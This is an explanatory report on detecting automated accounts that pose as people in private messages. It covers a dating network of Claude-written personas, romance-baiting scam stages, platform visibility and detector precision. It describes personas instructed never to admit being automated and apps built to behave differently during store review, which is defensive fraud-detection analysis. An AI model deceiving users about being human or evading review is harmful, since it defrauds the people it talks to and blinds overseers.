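# Detecting Automated Accounts That Pose as People in Private Messages

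## What AI personas in private messages are and how they are run

Some accounts on dating apps, messengers and social networks pose as people while software writes their messages. Spammers ran such accounts before language models existed, but the older programs followed fixed scripts and were usually easy to spot as soon as the other person said something unexpected. A language model can answer almost anything, in many languages, for weeks, which is why fraudsters and makers of fake dating apps have started using them. Platforms, AI companies and the people receiving the messages now have to work out whether a person is writing them.

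Some AI personas run without any human attention, while others have a paid worker who taps on replies that a model has drafted. In the best-documented recent case, one company ran both kinds at the same time.

### A dating network with 4,700 invented people

The case appears in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic labels it GTG-15001 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's name for an actor it has seen abusing AI). An app studio based in China had built more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 distinct AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude ran those conversations, which totaled about 2.36 million messages.

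Spread evenly, that comes to roughly 36 messages a day and five or six conversation partners for each persona, which a talkative person on a dating app could match. Some personas were busier than average, but the operation reached its scale through the number of invented people, so no single profile needed to look unusually active.

The studio made money by charging users to keep talking. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins. The software faked likes and profile visitors to keep users interested, and it tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The operator had instructed the personas never to admit to being automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls.

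Deflection eventually stops working, so the studio also recruited gig workers by invitation. It mixed their profiles into the same feed, with about one real person to every three AI personas. The workers appeared on live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude could not do, and this persuaded doubters that the app was genuine. The studio paid them per message, per call and per follow. When no worker was free, the software could play a pre-recorded "video" instead.

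The human workers' replies were also partly automated. For each match, a smaller model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. The worker's choice overrode any reply Claude was about to send on its own, which suggests that a single thread could contain some messages a person had picked and others no person had read.

An *automated account* is a messaging or social account on which software chooses and sends the messages. An *AI persona* is an invented human identity for which a language model writes the messages. A *hybrid account* is one that a person and software run together, as the gig workers did with their suggested replies. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs automated or hybrid accounts, here the app studio. The *model supplier* is the company whose language model writes the messages, usually reached through a paid programming interface.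 The studio used several suppliers at once. Claude wrote the personas' messages, the smaller model drafted replies for the workers and scored faces for attractiveness, and a third model produced the profile pictures.

AI companies' publications on fraud repeatedly describe operations that combine people and AI. Anthropic (2025) had earlier described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that sold ready-made messages to romance scammers and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". The scammers chatted with victims themselves, using the bot's messages. Anthropic now calls the dating network a cousin of that service, at a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia and aimed at young Indonesian men, that used both an automated chatbot and staff who typed requests into ChatGPT. OpenAI called this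 mixture unusual. In *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that the agency probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, luring them in with advertisements and then pressing them to complete "tasks" that required large payments.

A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had noted that the offenders the company banned, including a Cambodian scam network, generally fitted AI into their existing routines and rarely built new ones around it. This is a reason to expect hybrids to stay common. AI companies found all of these cases on their own services. An operator who runs a freely downloadable model on rented computers leaves no trace with any AI company, so the published cases give a good idea of how such operations work but almost no idea of how many there are.

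### Automated, deceptive or fraudulent

People who complain about bots in their messages usually mean one of three things: software is writing and sending the messages, the account misleads them about who or what they are talking to, or somebody is using the account to take their money. Surveys tend not to separate these. Fike (2026), in *'Chatfishing' Is Becoming a Thing on Dating Apps*, cites a Boston University survey in which half the respondents thought dating apps had too many chatbots pretending to be people, but we can't tell how many of them had met a chatbot, a scammer, or a real person who wrote dull messages.

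In practice, the three do not always occur together. A customer-service bot that opens with a notice that it is an AI is fully automated but deceives nobody. Such a notice is a *disclosure*, which means telling a person that they are talking to an AI, either unprompted or when asked. Yet the bot may behave much like a fake dating profile, answering quickly at any hour and holding many conversations at once. A detector that looks for software will find this bot as readily as one that poses as a person, and perhaps more readily, since its operator has no reason to hide the automation.

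Daters who let a chatbot write their flirtatious messages are a harder and much more common case. According to the Associated Press (2026), daters most often use AI chatbots to draft messages to possible matches and interpret the replies. Fike reports a 2025 study by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute in which 26% of singles used AI to help with dating, more than four times the previous year's share. That figure covers any kind of help, so the share who let a model write their messages must be smaller. Still, Rizz, an app that suggests lines for dating chats, had drawn roughly 1.5 million monthly users, according to Scientific American.

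It is debatable whether the dater is deceptive. The name, the face and the wish to meet somebody are all real, but the recipient is judging a possible partner by a conversation that a model drafted. Kathryn Coduto, a media scholar whom Fike quotes, worries about people who have a great exchange with an AI and then meet a person who is nothing like it. A defender could answer that friends have always helped with love letters, and that people writing in a second language have good reasons to want help. Either way, it is not fraud, but it works the same way as the gig worker's arrangement in the April network, where a model drafts messages and a human picks and sends them. The text alone will not distinguish the two, and neither will a check of the profile picture, since a verified photo shows only that the face is genuine.

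Now consider a worker whom traffickers hold in a compound in Myanmar and force to send romantic messages from a script. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed people who had done this, and one of them said of the scripted dialogues that "we just had to copy and paste". A living person reads every incoming message and answers it by hand. The account is not automated at all, although it is thoroughly deceptive and its purpose is theft. A perfect detector of automation would let it through. (The person at the keyboard is also a victim of a crime, which matters for what anyone does after detecting the account.)

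Of the four personas, only the fully automated one in the April network fits all three complaints. Software chose and sent the messages, the apps advertised human company, and users paid for it. If the studio had told users that the profiles were AI characters, the same software and conversations would have been a companion app, which people buy knowingly. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service.

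A platform needs to decide what to detect before it decides how. Reply timing and writing style are evidence of automation but weak evidence of fraud. A request for money or a link to a fake investment site is better evidence of fraud. A platform that tries to remove "AI accounts" may remove people who use AI to help write their dating messages, while missing human workers who follow scripts.

### How romance-baiting divides the work

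Romance-baiting is fraud that builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Much of the literature uses the term "pig butchering", which Gressel and colleagues avoid because they consider it dehumanising. Romance-baiting is an organised industry, and its division of labour largely determines which tasks software takes over.

Much of what outsiders know about that division comes from interviews that Gressel and colleagues conducted between 2022 and 2025, mainly about compounds in Southeast Asia. They interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions as team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, interviewed only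 people who were physically safe, and made no recordings. Two researchers then independently sorted a shared part of the notes by theme and agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Evidence from inside a criminal business is rarely much better than this, but the sample includes only people the researchers could reach, and most of them had worked in low-level roles.

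The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

In the **hook** stage, workers make first contact and sort the targets. They buy identity documents for $70 to $100, use them to set up social media or dating profiles, and send messages in bulk. They often open with a "wrong number" text, then apologise and make small talk. Within the first few exchanges, the worker has to collect the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep voicing doubts.

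**Line** is the middle stage and lasts weeks or months. The worker becomes part of the target's day by sending good-morning messages, asking about lunch, offering sympathy, and telling a life story partly matched to the target's own. The persona is usually attractive, well off and self-made. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a field chosen because most men would not ask about the details. The worker gradually introduces investing as friendly mentoring. If the target insists on seeing a face, the operation may arrange a short video call with a stand-in or with face-swapping software.

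**Sinker** is the theft. The worker hands the target over to a senior specialist, who brings the victim onto a fake investment platform (one interviewee said a copy of such a platform costs a little over $200, including source code). The victim makes a small profit and can often withdraw it. The scammers then press the victim to invest more, quickly. When the victim tries to take money out, they invent fees, account freezes and system errors to extract more. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

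The researchers reconstructed the structure of one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, from floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that personnel officers confirmed. Some 87% of the staff, around 260 people, worked on Hook and Line. The other 13% were upper management, who handled Sinker along with strategy, money laundering and the technical systems, so fewer than 13% of the staff carried out the final theft.

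The argument that these scams are well suited to automation rests mainly on the 87% figure, which describes only one division. Interviewees from other places described the same split between junior chatters and senior closers, which supports the pattern but not the exact percentage. The figure also measures how many people do conversational work, not how much of that work a model could do unaided. Automation is plausible because the work is typed and repetitive, and it comes with a playbook written so that a newcomer with no social gifts can follow it.

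From late 2024, the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The table below lists the uses the interviewees described. The researchers reported frequency in broad bands because 34 interviews are too few to support finer percentages.

| Use of AI | How common among the 34 interviews | Stage it serves |
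|---|---|---|
| Polishing the tone of drafts, translating, drafting replies from the chat so far | Routine (at least 75%) | Mostly Line |
| Face-swapping for short "verification" calls, consistent pictures of the persona | Routine (at least 75%) | Line |
| Machine-written variations on the opening message | Emerging (under 35%) | Hook |
| Shared collections of prompts, one worker handling several chats at once with a model's help | Emerging (under 35%) | Hook and Line |

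The typical romance-baiting account of 2025 was a hybrid account, in which a worker pasted the victim's messages into a model and pasted its answers back. Gressel and colleagues had heard of operations that automated Hook, and they saw automation increasingly reaching into the early part of Line. They had no report of a syndicate that had automated all of Line.

Insiders said the obstacle to switching from trafficked labour to a model was cost, because the labour was still cheaper than paying a supplier for the model's output. But a model can keep up many conversations in many languages, and it does not have to be housed in a compound that police can raid. It may also be better at the job, since participants in the researchers' own seven-day chat experiment trusted the model more than the human partner. The researchers expect switching to become worthwhile as prices fall and raids increase,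 and they call full automation inevitable. That is a strong forecast for a trade that has so far preferred to add tools to existing staff.

The April 2026 dating network was a different business from romance-baiting, but it bears on the forecast because its commercial operator ran Line-style conversations with thousands of people at once, and software wrote most of the messages. The app studio probably got there first for economic reasons. In romance-baiting, the weeks of chat are an expense that the final theft has to repay, and the syndicate already has a captive workforce to do the chatting. The studio sold the chat itself. Each message used up quota that the user had to refill, so the studio had no final stage to prepare for and never had to risk everything on one conversation.

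In all 145 insider accounts, senior specialists handled the final stage, Sinker. It is short, and a clumsy reply can waste months of preparation. The specialist has to improvise when the victim resists or a relative intervenes, while keeping the fake platform, the invented transactions and the laundering consistent with what the victim is told. Using a model would save little in wages, because few people do this work, and would put the whole return at risk. This reasoning holds even if models are persuasive, but it would weaken if syndicates came to believe that a model made fewer mistakes than their best closers. The interviews, which ended in 2025, contain no sign of that belief.

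This complicates detection because the messages most likely to be automated are the early, friendly ones, which contain nothing criminal, while the messages that would prove the fraud are the most likely to have been written by a person.

### Who can see what

Whether anyone notices an AI persona depends on which part of the operation they can observe, and nobody observes all of it. *End-to-end encryption* lets only the two people's devices read a message, so the platform carrying it cannot. The platform can still see at least some of the *metadata*, which are the facts about messages other than their content, such as sender, time, frequency and device. Messengers differ in how much metadata they keep.

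| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging platform without end-to-end encryption | Text and pictures, metadata, the account's history, complaints from users | Whether a person or a program composed a message; anything after the chat moves elsewhere |
| Messaging platform with end-to-end encryption | Metadata, so far as the service keeps them; profile details; messages that a recipient chooses to report | All other message content |
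| The recipient's phone | Text on the screen after decryption, if the system software has permission to look | The operator's equipment; the persona's conversations with other people |
| App store | The app as the developer submits it, the developer's account, purchases through the store, reviews and complaints | Conversations inside the app; features that the developer reveals only after review; payments through outside processors |
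| Model supplier | The operator's instructions, the text that the operator sends in, the model's replies, the paying account | Where a reply ends up; lines written by people or by other suppliers' models; usually the money |
| Phone carrier | Numbers, times and text of ordinary SMS messages; call records; the amount and timing of data traffic | What people write inside encrypted messaging apps |
| Bank | The customer's payments, the payee, and how both compare with the customer's habits | The conversation that led to a payment; what happens to money after it has left for a cryptocurrency exchange |
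| Recipient | The whole conversation, in every app it passes through, and the request for money | Who or what is typing; how many others are hearing the same story |

The recipient has the most complete record of the conversation but the least means of interpreting it. A person in the second month of a romance has seen every message, but does not know that the same persona is having similar conversations with five other people. The messaging platform can compare thousands of accounts and notice that many of them behave alike, but it may be unable to read their messages.

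The April network shows how an operator can exploit these partial views, because each outside company saw only a part that could pass for something ordinary. The studio that created the personas also owned the apps where users chatted, so no independent messaging platform was in a position to spot them. Apple and Google could examine the apps before admitting them to their stores, but Anthropic found that the studio had built the apps to behave differently during review, had varied the code so that the stores would not link the 20-odd versions to one another, and could hide the feature that sent payments to outside processors. Anthropic held the text of the conversations, but its investigators say that the money-making and the deception were not visible from inside any one exchange. The supplier of the smaller model saw three suggested replies at a time, written for a human worker.

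Much of the useful work therefore depends on companies and researchers sharing partial information. Anthropic sent the store-related details to Apple and Google, and the findings about other models to the companies that made them. Its investigation of the Telegram bot had started with a tip from an independent researcher. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and ended with the removal of a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance, investment, gambling and impersonation scams. WhatsApp chats are end-to-end encrypted, so the lead presumably came from metadata, user reports or something outside the chats. OpenAI could then look at what the same people had asked its model to write.

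### What disappears when the chat moves

Unlike the studio, which built its own dating apps, romance-baiting operators start on someone else's platform and then leave it. Gressel and colleagues found that during the Hook stage, workers encourage promising targets to move to an encrypted messenger, on the pretext of privacy. The researchers say the move is meant to begin isolating the target and to remove the risk that the first platform's safeguards will catch the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes one romance-baiting network that worked across X, Facebook, Instagram and LINE, a messenger popular in Japan and Southeast Asia.

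When a pair moves their conversation off a dating app, the first thing the app loses is the text. Suppose the app can read its users' messages and runs a good detector on them. If the pair leaves after two days and the romance lasts two months, the detector has only two days of greetings to judge. The app can't read the messages from later weeks, when a model's habits might begin to show and the talk turns to investments.

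The second loss is context. The messaging company can see that two phone numbers have begun to exchange messages regularly, but not that the two met on a dating app the day before, that one of them sent the same greeting to 80 others, or that the profile used a purchased identity. The exchange therefore looks like any new friendship. The dating app chat may be the only record either company can search that links the dating profile to the phone number.

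If the dating app later identifies the profile as fraudulent and deletes it, the target may never find out, because they have stopped using that chat. The persona continues the conversation on the messenger, and the company that runs the messenger has no reason to act unless the two companies share information.

Unreported scams gradually weaken a platform's detectors. The platform trains them on known scams, which it identifies mostly through victims' complaints. A victim of romance-baiting discovers the fraud months later, on a different service, after losing money on a website with no visible link to the dating app. Some victims report the original profile, but many do not, and the dating app then keeps the conversation on record as a short, pleasant exchange between two people who went on to talk elsewhere.

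People who like each other on a dating app also commonly swap numbers and continue talking elsewhere, so a platform that treated every such move as a warning sign would mostly bother genuine matches. How soon someone asks to move might help a little, since an operator has reason to leave early, but plenty of honest people dislike chatting inside dating apps and leave early too.

Even when messages are encrypted, the whole thread normally stays on the recipient's phone, and the recipient can show it to a friend, a bank or the police. The messaging service keeps some metadata and the bank sees any transfers, but apart from the operator, only the recipient has both sides of the conversation. By the time money is transferred, the operator has spent weeks giving the recipient reasons not to show the thread to anyone.

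## Deciding how many errors a platform can afford

A dating app often has only a few days to judge a new conversation before the pair moves elsewhere. Its detector will miss some automated accounts and wrongly flag some humans. On most services, nearly all conversations are between real people, so even a small rate of wrongly flagging humans can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

### Precision depends on the base rate

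Anyone who has to act on a flag mostly wants to know the detector's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on three quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all conversations that involve an automated account. The *true positive rate* is the share of automated accounts that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of human accounts that it flags.

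precision = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The top of the fraction counts correct flags, and the bottom counts all flags, right and wrong.

Suppose a platform carries 100 million first-contact conversations, those between accounts that have never written to each other, and 0.5% of them involve an automated account. Suppose the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. All four numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

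- Of the 500,000 automated conversations, the detector flags 450,000 and misses 50,000.
- Of the 99.5 million human conversations, it flags 995,000.
- Of the 1,445,000 flags in total, 450,000 are correct, so precision is 31%.

This detector classifies about 99% of conversations correctly, but more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. Only 0.5% of the conversations involve automated accounts, so a program that never flagged anyone would be right 99.5% of the time.

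Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) did the same calculation for a defence against faked voice and video calls in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. They also assumed that the defence stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of legitimate calls, so their results can go in the same table as the example above, which supplies the 0.5% row.

| Base rate | Precision | Wrong flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
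| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 31.1% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 111 |

The detector is the same in every row, so its area under the ROC curve, a common summary score for how well a detector ranks automated cases above human ones, would also be the same. That makes the score a poor guide to what happens in use. A laboratory test with equal numbers of human and automated accounts is also a poor guide, because the example detector would reach 99% precision there.

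*PhreshPhish* (2025) measured the effect by testing four detectors of phishing websites on collections in which the share of phishing pages ranged from 5% down to 0.05%. All four performed worse as phishing became rarer. Security researchers have known about the problem since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for software that looks for intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited his argument and found that the field still had no clear idea how low a false alarm rate must be to count as low.

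By the formula, the example platform can make about 23,700 wrong flags alongside its 450,000 correct ones and still reach 95% precision. Across 99.5 million human conversations, that is a false positive rate of 0.024%, or about one in 4,200.

Platforms usually get there by raising the detector's threshold so that it flags only the clearest cases, but the detector then catches fewer automated accounts. If it caught 40% of them, it would make only 200,000 correct flags and 23,700 wrong ones. Precision would be 89%, and the platform would have to raise the threshold again. It would also be hard to confirm the error rate. A test on 10,000 conversations known to be human would produce two or three wrong flags on average, too few to tell a rate of 0.024% from one twice as high.

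### What a second signal adds

A platform can also require two signals to agree before it flags anyone. Before any test, the odds that a conversation in the example is automated are 1 to 199. The detector flags 90% of automated conversations and 1% of human ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. They become 90 to 199, which is the 31% precision from before. A second, independent signal of equal strength multiplies the odds by 90 again, to 8,100 to 199 (about 41 to 1). Precision rises to about 98%, but the two signals together catch only 81% of the automated conversations.

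That result holds only if the signals are independent, meaning that a human who trips one is no more likely than any other human to trip the other. Real signals are seldom independent, because the same habits trip both. A shop owner who answers strangers with saved replies responds fast and repeats herself, so both her timing and her text look automated. If 30% of the humans the first signal wrongly flagged also tripped the second, instead of 1%, the platform would have about 298,500 wrong flags and precision would be 58%.

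Two classifiers that read the same messages probably wrongly flag many of the same people. A text classifier and a check based on device evidence probably share fewer of these errors, though both could flag a person who runs a business from a desktop computer. A platform should measure the overlap on accounts it knows to be human before multiplying the false positive rates.

### Errors accumulate over a long conversation

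The example gives each conversation one verdict. A detector that checks every message as it arrives, and flags the account as soon as one looks machine-written, can wrongly flag a human at each message. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the formula for this risk. If the detector judges a share δ of human texts correctly, the chance that it has wrongly flagged a human after T texts is 1 − δ^T, which approaches 1 as T grows. With an error rate of 0.1% per message, δ is 0.999, and the chance of wrongly flagging a human over 200 messages is about 18%.

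Longer conversations also give the detector more chances to catch an automated account, but this does not make up for the additional humans it wrongly flags. Suppose it flags 2% of an automated account's messages and 0.1% of a human's. After 200 messages, it will have flagged 98% of automated accounts and 18% of humans. An automated account is then only about five times as likely as a human to have been flagged, compared with 20 times for a single message. If 0.5% of accounts are automated, fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts would be automated.

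These figures assume that errors are independent across messages. In practice, errors cluster on the few people whose writing style resembles a model's. The total share of humans wrongly flagged is then lower than 18%, but those few are flagged repeatedly.

The simplest repair is to divide the permitted error among the messages. To keep the total under 1% over 200 messages, each check may err only 0.005% of the time, and a threshold that strict will miss most machine-written messages. Chen and Wang propose a better way, which adds up weak evidence across messages. Their procedure works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the unknown writer is a machine:

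1. For each new message, the program also draws a text from a collection that humans wrote, and an existing detector scores both.
2. The gambler bets on the difference between the two scores, and the stake adjusts to what earlier rounds have shown.
3. If the unknown writer's scores have the same average as the human collection, no betting strategy can expect to make a profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α to at most α, however long the game lasts.
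4. The program declares the writer a machine when the money reaches 1/α. For a total error of 1%, that means 100 times the starting sum.

The guarantee covers the whole conversation, and the platform does not have to decide in advance how many messages to read. But it protects only humans whose average score matches the collection's average. Someone who writes in a second language, or in a dialect missing from the collection, may have a different average. If so, the procedure will eventually classify that person as a machine, because it detects any lasting difference. A platform that used it for private chats would need a comparison collection of private chats from people as varied as its users.

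Wrong flags also accumulate, though more slowly, when a platform gives one verdict per conversation but repeats the check every month. If each check wrongly flagged a random 1% of honest users, about 11% of them would be flagged at least once within a year.

### Estimating the base rate

The 0.5% in the example is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it, so a platform needs to estimate the true figure. Researchers have three main sources of evidence, and each lacks essential information.

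**Decoy accounts** are profiles of invented people that researchers put online for scammers to find. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that runs such decoys with a language model. The researchers created profiles on Truth Social and Bluesky for 37 invented Americans in their thirties to seventies. The software liked and reposted popular content to make the accounts visible, but it never wrote to anyone first. A human reviewed each incoming message and chose whether to reply. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the decoys, about 18 per decoy per week, and the system held conversations with 568 of them.

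That figure is a useful measure of how much fraud reaches a visible, friendly-looking stranger on those two sites, but it isn't a base rate, because Spokoyny and colleagues did not publish how many honest people also wrote to the decoys. The decoys spoke only English, and the researchers chose the two sites because pilot runs had found many scammers there.

A study by the company BeeSafe AI has the same gap. According to SC Media's *Talk to the LLM*, co-founder Ariana Mirian told a security conference in August 2026 that the company's decoys had held more than 1,000 conversations, lasting seven or eight days on average. After about ten exchanges, it was usually clear whether the other person was a scammer or had texted a wrong number, and the system ended the conversations with honest people. Calculating a base rate would have required counting those conversations too.

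Some decoy systems send the first message. *Anansi* (2026) describes software that writes to people already identified as job scammers, so its sample consists almost entirely of them. The sample can show how these scammers work but not how common they are.

Decoys also measure fraud rather than automation. Mirian said that "for the most part, it's still humans on the other end", which is compatible with the hybrid accounts that Gressel and colleagues described. Chatterbox seems to have encountered one when a scammer sent a decoy the message "please improve this sentence", evidently an instruction meant for a language model. A platform's base rate could be many times higher if it counts hybrid accounts as automated than if it counts only accounts that no person attends.

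User reports come from real conversations in every language the service supports, but people report what annoys them. WhatsApp publishes monthly figures for India under the country's information technology rules. Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026) lists 4,429,500 bans for October 2026, 1,052,700 of them (24%) made before any user had reported the account. Recipients report bulk spam because it irritates them at once, but they may not report an AI persona that is still pleasant in its second week.

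Ban counts are an unreliable substitute for a base rate. WhatsApp has more than 500 million users in India, according to DT Next, so October's bans equal roughly 0.9% of them. Editorji's *WhatsApp says it banned over 2.2 million Indian accounts in September* (2021) reported the company's statement that over 95% of bans were for unauthorised automated or bulk messaging. That statement is five years old, and a spammer who registers a new number after every ban is counted repeatedly. The count also leaves out every automated account that WhatsApp missed.

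Model suppliers' disclosures can be very precise about single operators, such as the studio behind the April 2026 dating network. But Anthropic (2026) warns that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse", since it picked them for being notable or new. Suppliers also don't know how many human conversations took place on the same apps.

No messaging platform seems to publish the share of its private conversations that are automated. The nearest figures come from a 2019 lawsuit against Match Group, which owns Match.com. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that up to 25 to 30% of the people who registered on Match.com each day were there to attempt scams. It further alleged that accounts Match had identified as fraudulent sent more than half of users' incoming instant messages and "favorites" during certain months from 2013 to 2016.

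Match (2019) replied that it knew of no data supporting the "more than half" claim, and that the vast majority of these accounts were spam, bots and people using the site for commercial purposes, not romance scammers. This makes the figure somewhat more relevant to automation, though Match's reply does not separate bots from human spammers. The allegation also covers only the worst months, years before anyone could run a persona on a modern language model. It counts messages and "favorites" rather than accounts. One spam account can send thousands, so its share of messages can be far larger than its share of accounts.

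Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts personal profiles made for businesses or pets as fake, so these percentages don't measure AI personas specifically.

Base rates can also differ widely between services. About 75% of the profiles in the April network's feed were AI personas, so more than 99% of the profiles the example detector flagged there would be AI personas. An app store testing a suspicious dating app from outside could therefore learn a lot from a mediocre detector that would be nearly useless on a large family messenger.

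A platform can try to estimate the base rate from the share of conversations its detector flags. If it knows both error rates, the base rate equals the share flagged minus the false positive rate, divided by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the example, the detector flags 1.445% of conversations, and the formula returns 0.5%. But if the platform believed the false positive rate was 1% and it was really 1.2%, the true base rate would be just under 0.3%. When automated accounts are rare, most flags are false positives, so a small mistake about the false positive rate causes a large error in the estimate. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, which is more honest than choosing one.

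### Matching the threshold to the action

Whether 31% precision is acceptable depends on what the platform does to the accounts it flags. Suppose acting against an automated account does good G, and taking the same action against a human does harm H. Acting is worthwhile when precision is above H ÷ (H + G). If a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as a correct ban does good, the platform needs precision above 95%. If a wrongful warning does a third as much harm as a correct warning does good, it needs precision above 25%.

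The next table applies this rule to five actions, using the example with 100 million conversations, a 0.5% base rate and 90% caught. The harm ratios are assumptions, and a platform would have to work out its own.

| Action | Harm to a human for each unit of good | Precision needed | Highest false positive rate | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent monitoring | 1/9 | 10% | 4.1% | 4,050,000 |
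| Warning to the recipient | 1/3 | 25% | 1.4% | 1,350,000 |
| Request for verification | 1 | 50% | 0.45% | 450,000 |
| Limits on messages | 4 | 80% | 0.11% | 112,500 |
| Ban with appeal | 19 | 95% | 0.024% | 23,700 |

The example detector's flags are right 31% of the time, which would justify monitoring and warnings but nothing stronger. Strictly, the rule applies to the least certain flag that the platform acts on. A batch of flags can be right 95% of the time overall because most of them are near certain, while the least certain are right only half the time and should get a milder response.

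**Silent monitoring** means the platform watches a flagged account more closely without changing anything the user can see. The harm to each person is small, but it puts millions of innocent people under extra scrutiny. A platform can go further and quietly hold back messages, as Match did for its paying members while it reviewed suspect accounts. According to an FTC figure reported by Fox Business, Match later confirmed as fraudulent 87.8% of the accounts whose messages it withheld between June 2016 and May 2018.

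The 87.8% figure is a rare published measure of precision from a real service, but it depends heavily on the base rate. If a quarter or more of new members were fraudulent, as the FTC alleged, a detector could reach that precision by flagging fraudsters only about 20 times as often as honest members. At a base rate of 0.5%, fewer than one in ten of the same detector's flags would be correct. The FTC also alleged that Match kept using messages from the suspect accounts in advertisements to non-subscribers, so a correct flag would have protected only the people who had already paid.

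A warning leaves the decision to the recipient, who has context the platform lacks. BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts* lists tools such as alerts about suspicious friend requests on Facebook and wider scam detection on Messenger. A wrong warning briefly interrupts the recipient and may lose the sender a friendship. The greater harm builds up slowly, because people who see two false warnings for every true one will learn to dismiss them all.

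**A request for verification** asks the flagged account to prove that a person is behind it. Most honest users can comply, so those flagged by mistake lose some time and privacy. The reply is also new evidence. In the example, 31% of flagged accounts are already automated. If 90% of humans pass the check and 90% of automated accounts fail it, 80% of the accounts that fail will be automated. Ho and colleagues suggest saving such checks for high-stakes moments, such as a large transfer. This disturbs fewer honest people, and the share of attacks is probably higher at those moments.

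Limits on messages, such as a daily cap on how many strangers an account may write to, hurt bulk spammers most. They would have done little to stop the April network, which spread its conversations over thousands of personas. They can also seriously harm a small business that answers customers through the same app.

A ban does the most damage when it is wrong, and an appeal reduces the damage only if it is quick. Outlook Business (2026) reported that in August 2026 WhatsApp locked some accounts out of every feature and told their owners that a review would typically take 24 hours. A company spokesperson said of its bans, "Sometimes we get this wrong". One user said her work depended on the app.

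Appeals are also the only public evidence of how often such bans are wrong, and they are weak evidence. In October 2026 WhatsApp received 15,328 ban appeals from India, about one for every 290 bans. It took action on 571 complaints of all kinds, a figure that includes new bans as well as restored accounts. That would imply an error rate below 0.02% for its bans, but wrongly banned people may give up or register another number instead of appealing, and the count misses them. Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* (2026) reports 9,421 appeals against 5,470,958 bans in April. Appeals per ban doubled in six months, which could mean that WhatsApp was making more mistakes or that more people had found the appeal form.

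## Detecting accounts from their behaviour without reading messages

WhatsApp bans millions of Indian accounts a month without being able to read their chats. It relies on when and how someone opened the account, which device and network the account uses, whom it messages, and how those people respond. Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* describes the method only in general terms, as machine learning aimed at fake accounts, fraud and bulk messaging, combined with users' blocks and reports.

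Signals that don't require reading messages matter more now that models write fluently. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) argues that detectors built on behaviour and technical traces should catch an operator however convincing the AI-written text is. This is partly right, because better writing doesn't change the phone a message was sent from. But some behavioural signals work only if an account writes a lot or messages many people, and an AI persona doesn't have to do either.

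### From registration to the first complaint

Before an account has sent anything, the platform knows its phone number or email address, its device, its network address and the time of sign-up. People who create accounts in bulk tend to leave patterns in these records, such as hundreds of sign-ups from one type of device within an hour. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted against about 575,000 accounts that a single operation had mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks the makers were probably storing them so they would look old when used. Sign-up records are almost the only evidence against accounts that have not yet done anything.

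Phone numbers also help identify automated accounts. Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (2026) reports that Pakistan's telecoms regulator asked Meta to close accounts running on deactivated or recycled numbers. The honest users whose accounts look most like these are emigrants who still use WhatsApp on a number from home after the SIM card has lapsed.

Links between accounts can reveal an operation whose individual accounts all look ordinary. A platform can search for them in four steps:

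1. It connects two accounts whenever they have used the same device, network address or payment card.
2. It weights each connection by how rare the shared item is. Two accounts on one phone are closely connected, while two of the 40,000 accounts behind a mobile carrier's shared address are hardly connected at all.
3. It marks the accounts it already knows to be fraudulent, from complaints, earlier bans or police information.
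4. It scores every other account by the strength of its connections to the marked ones, and investigates the highest scores.

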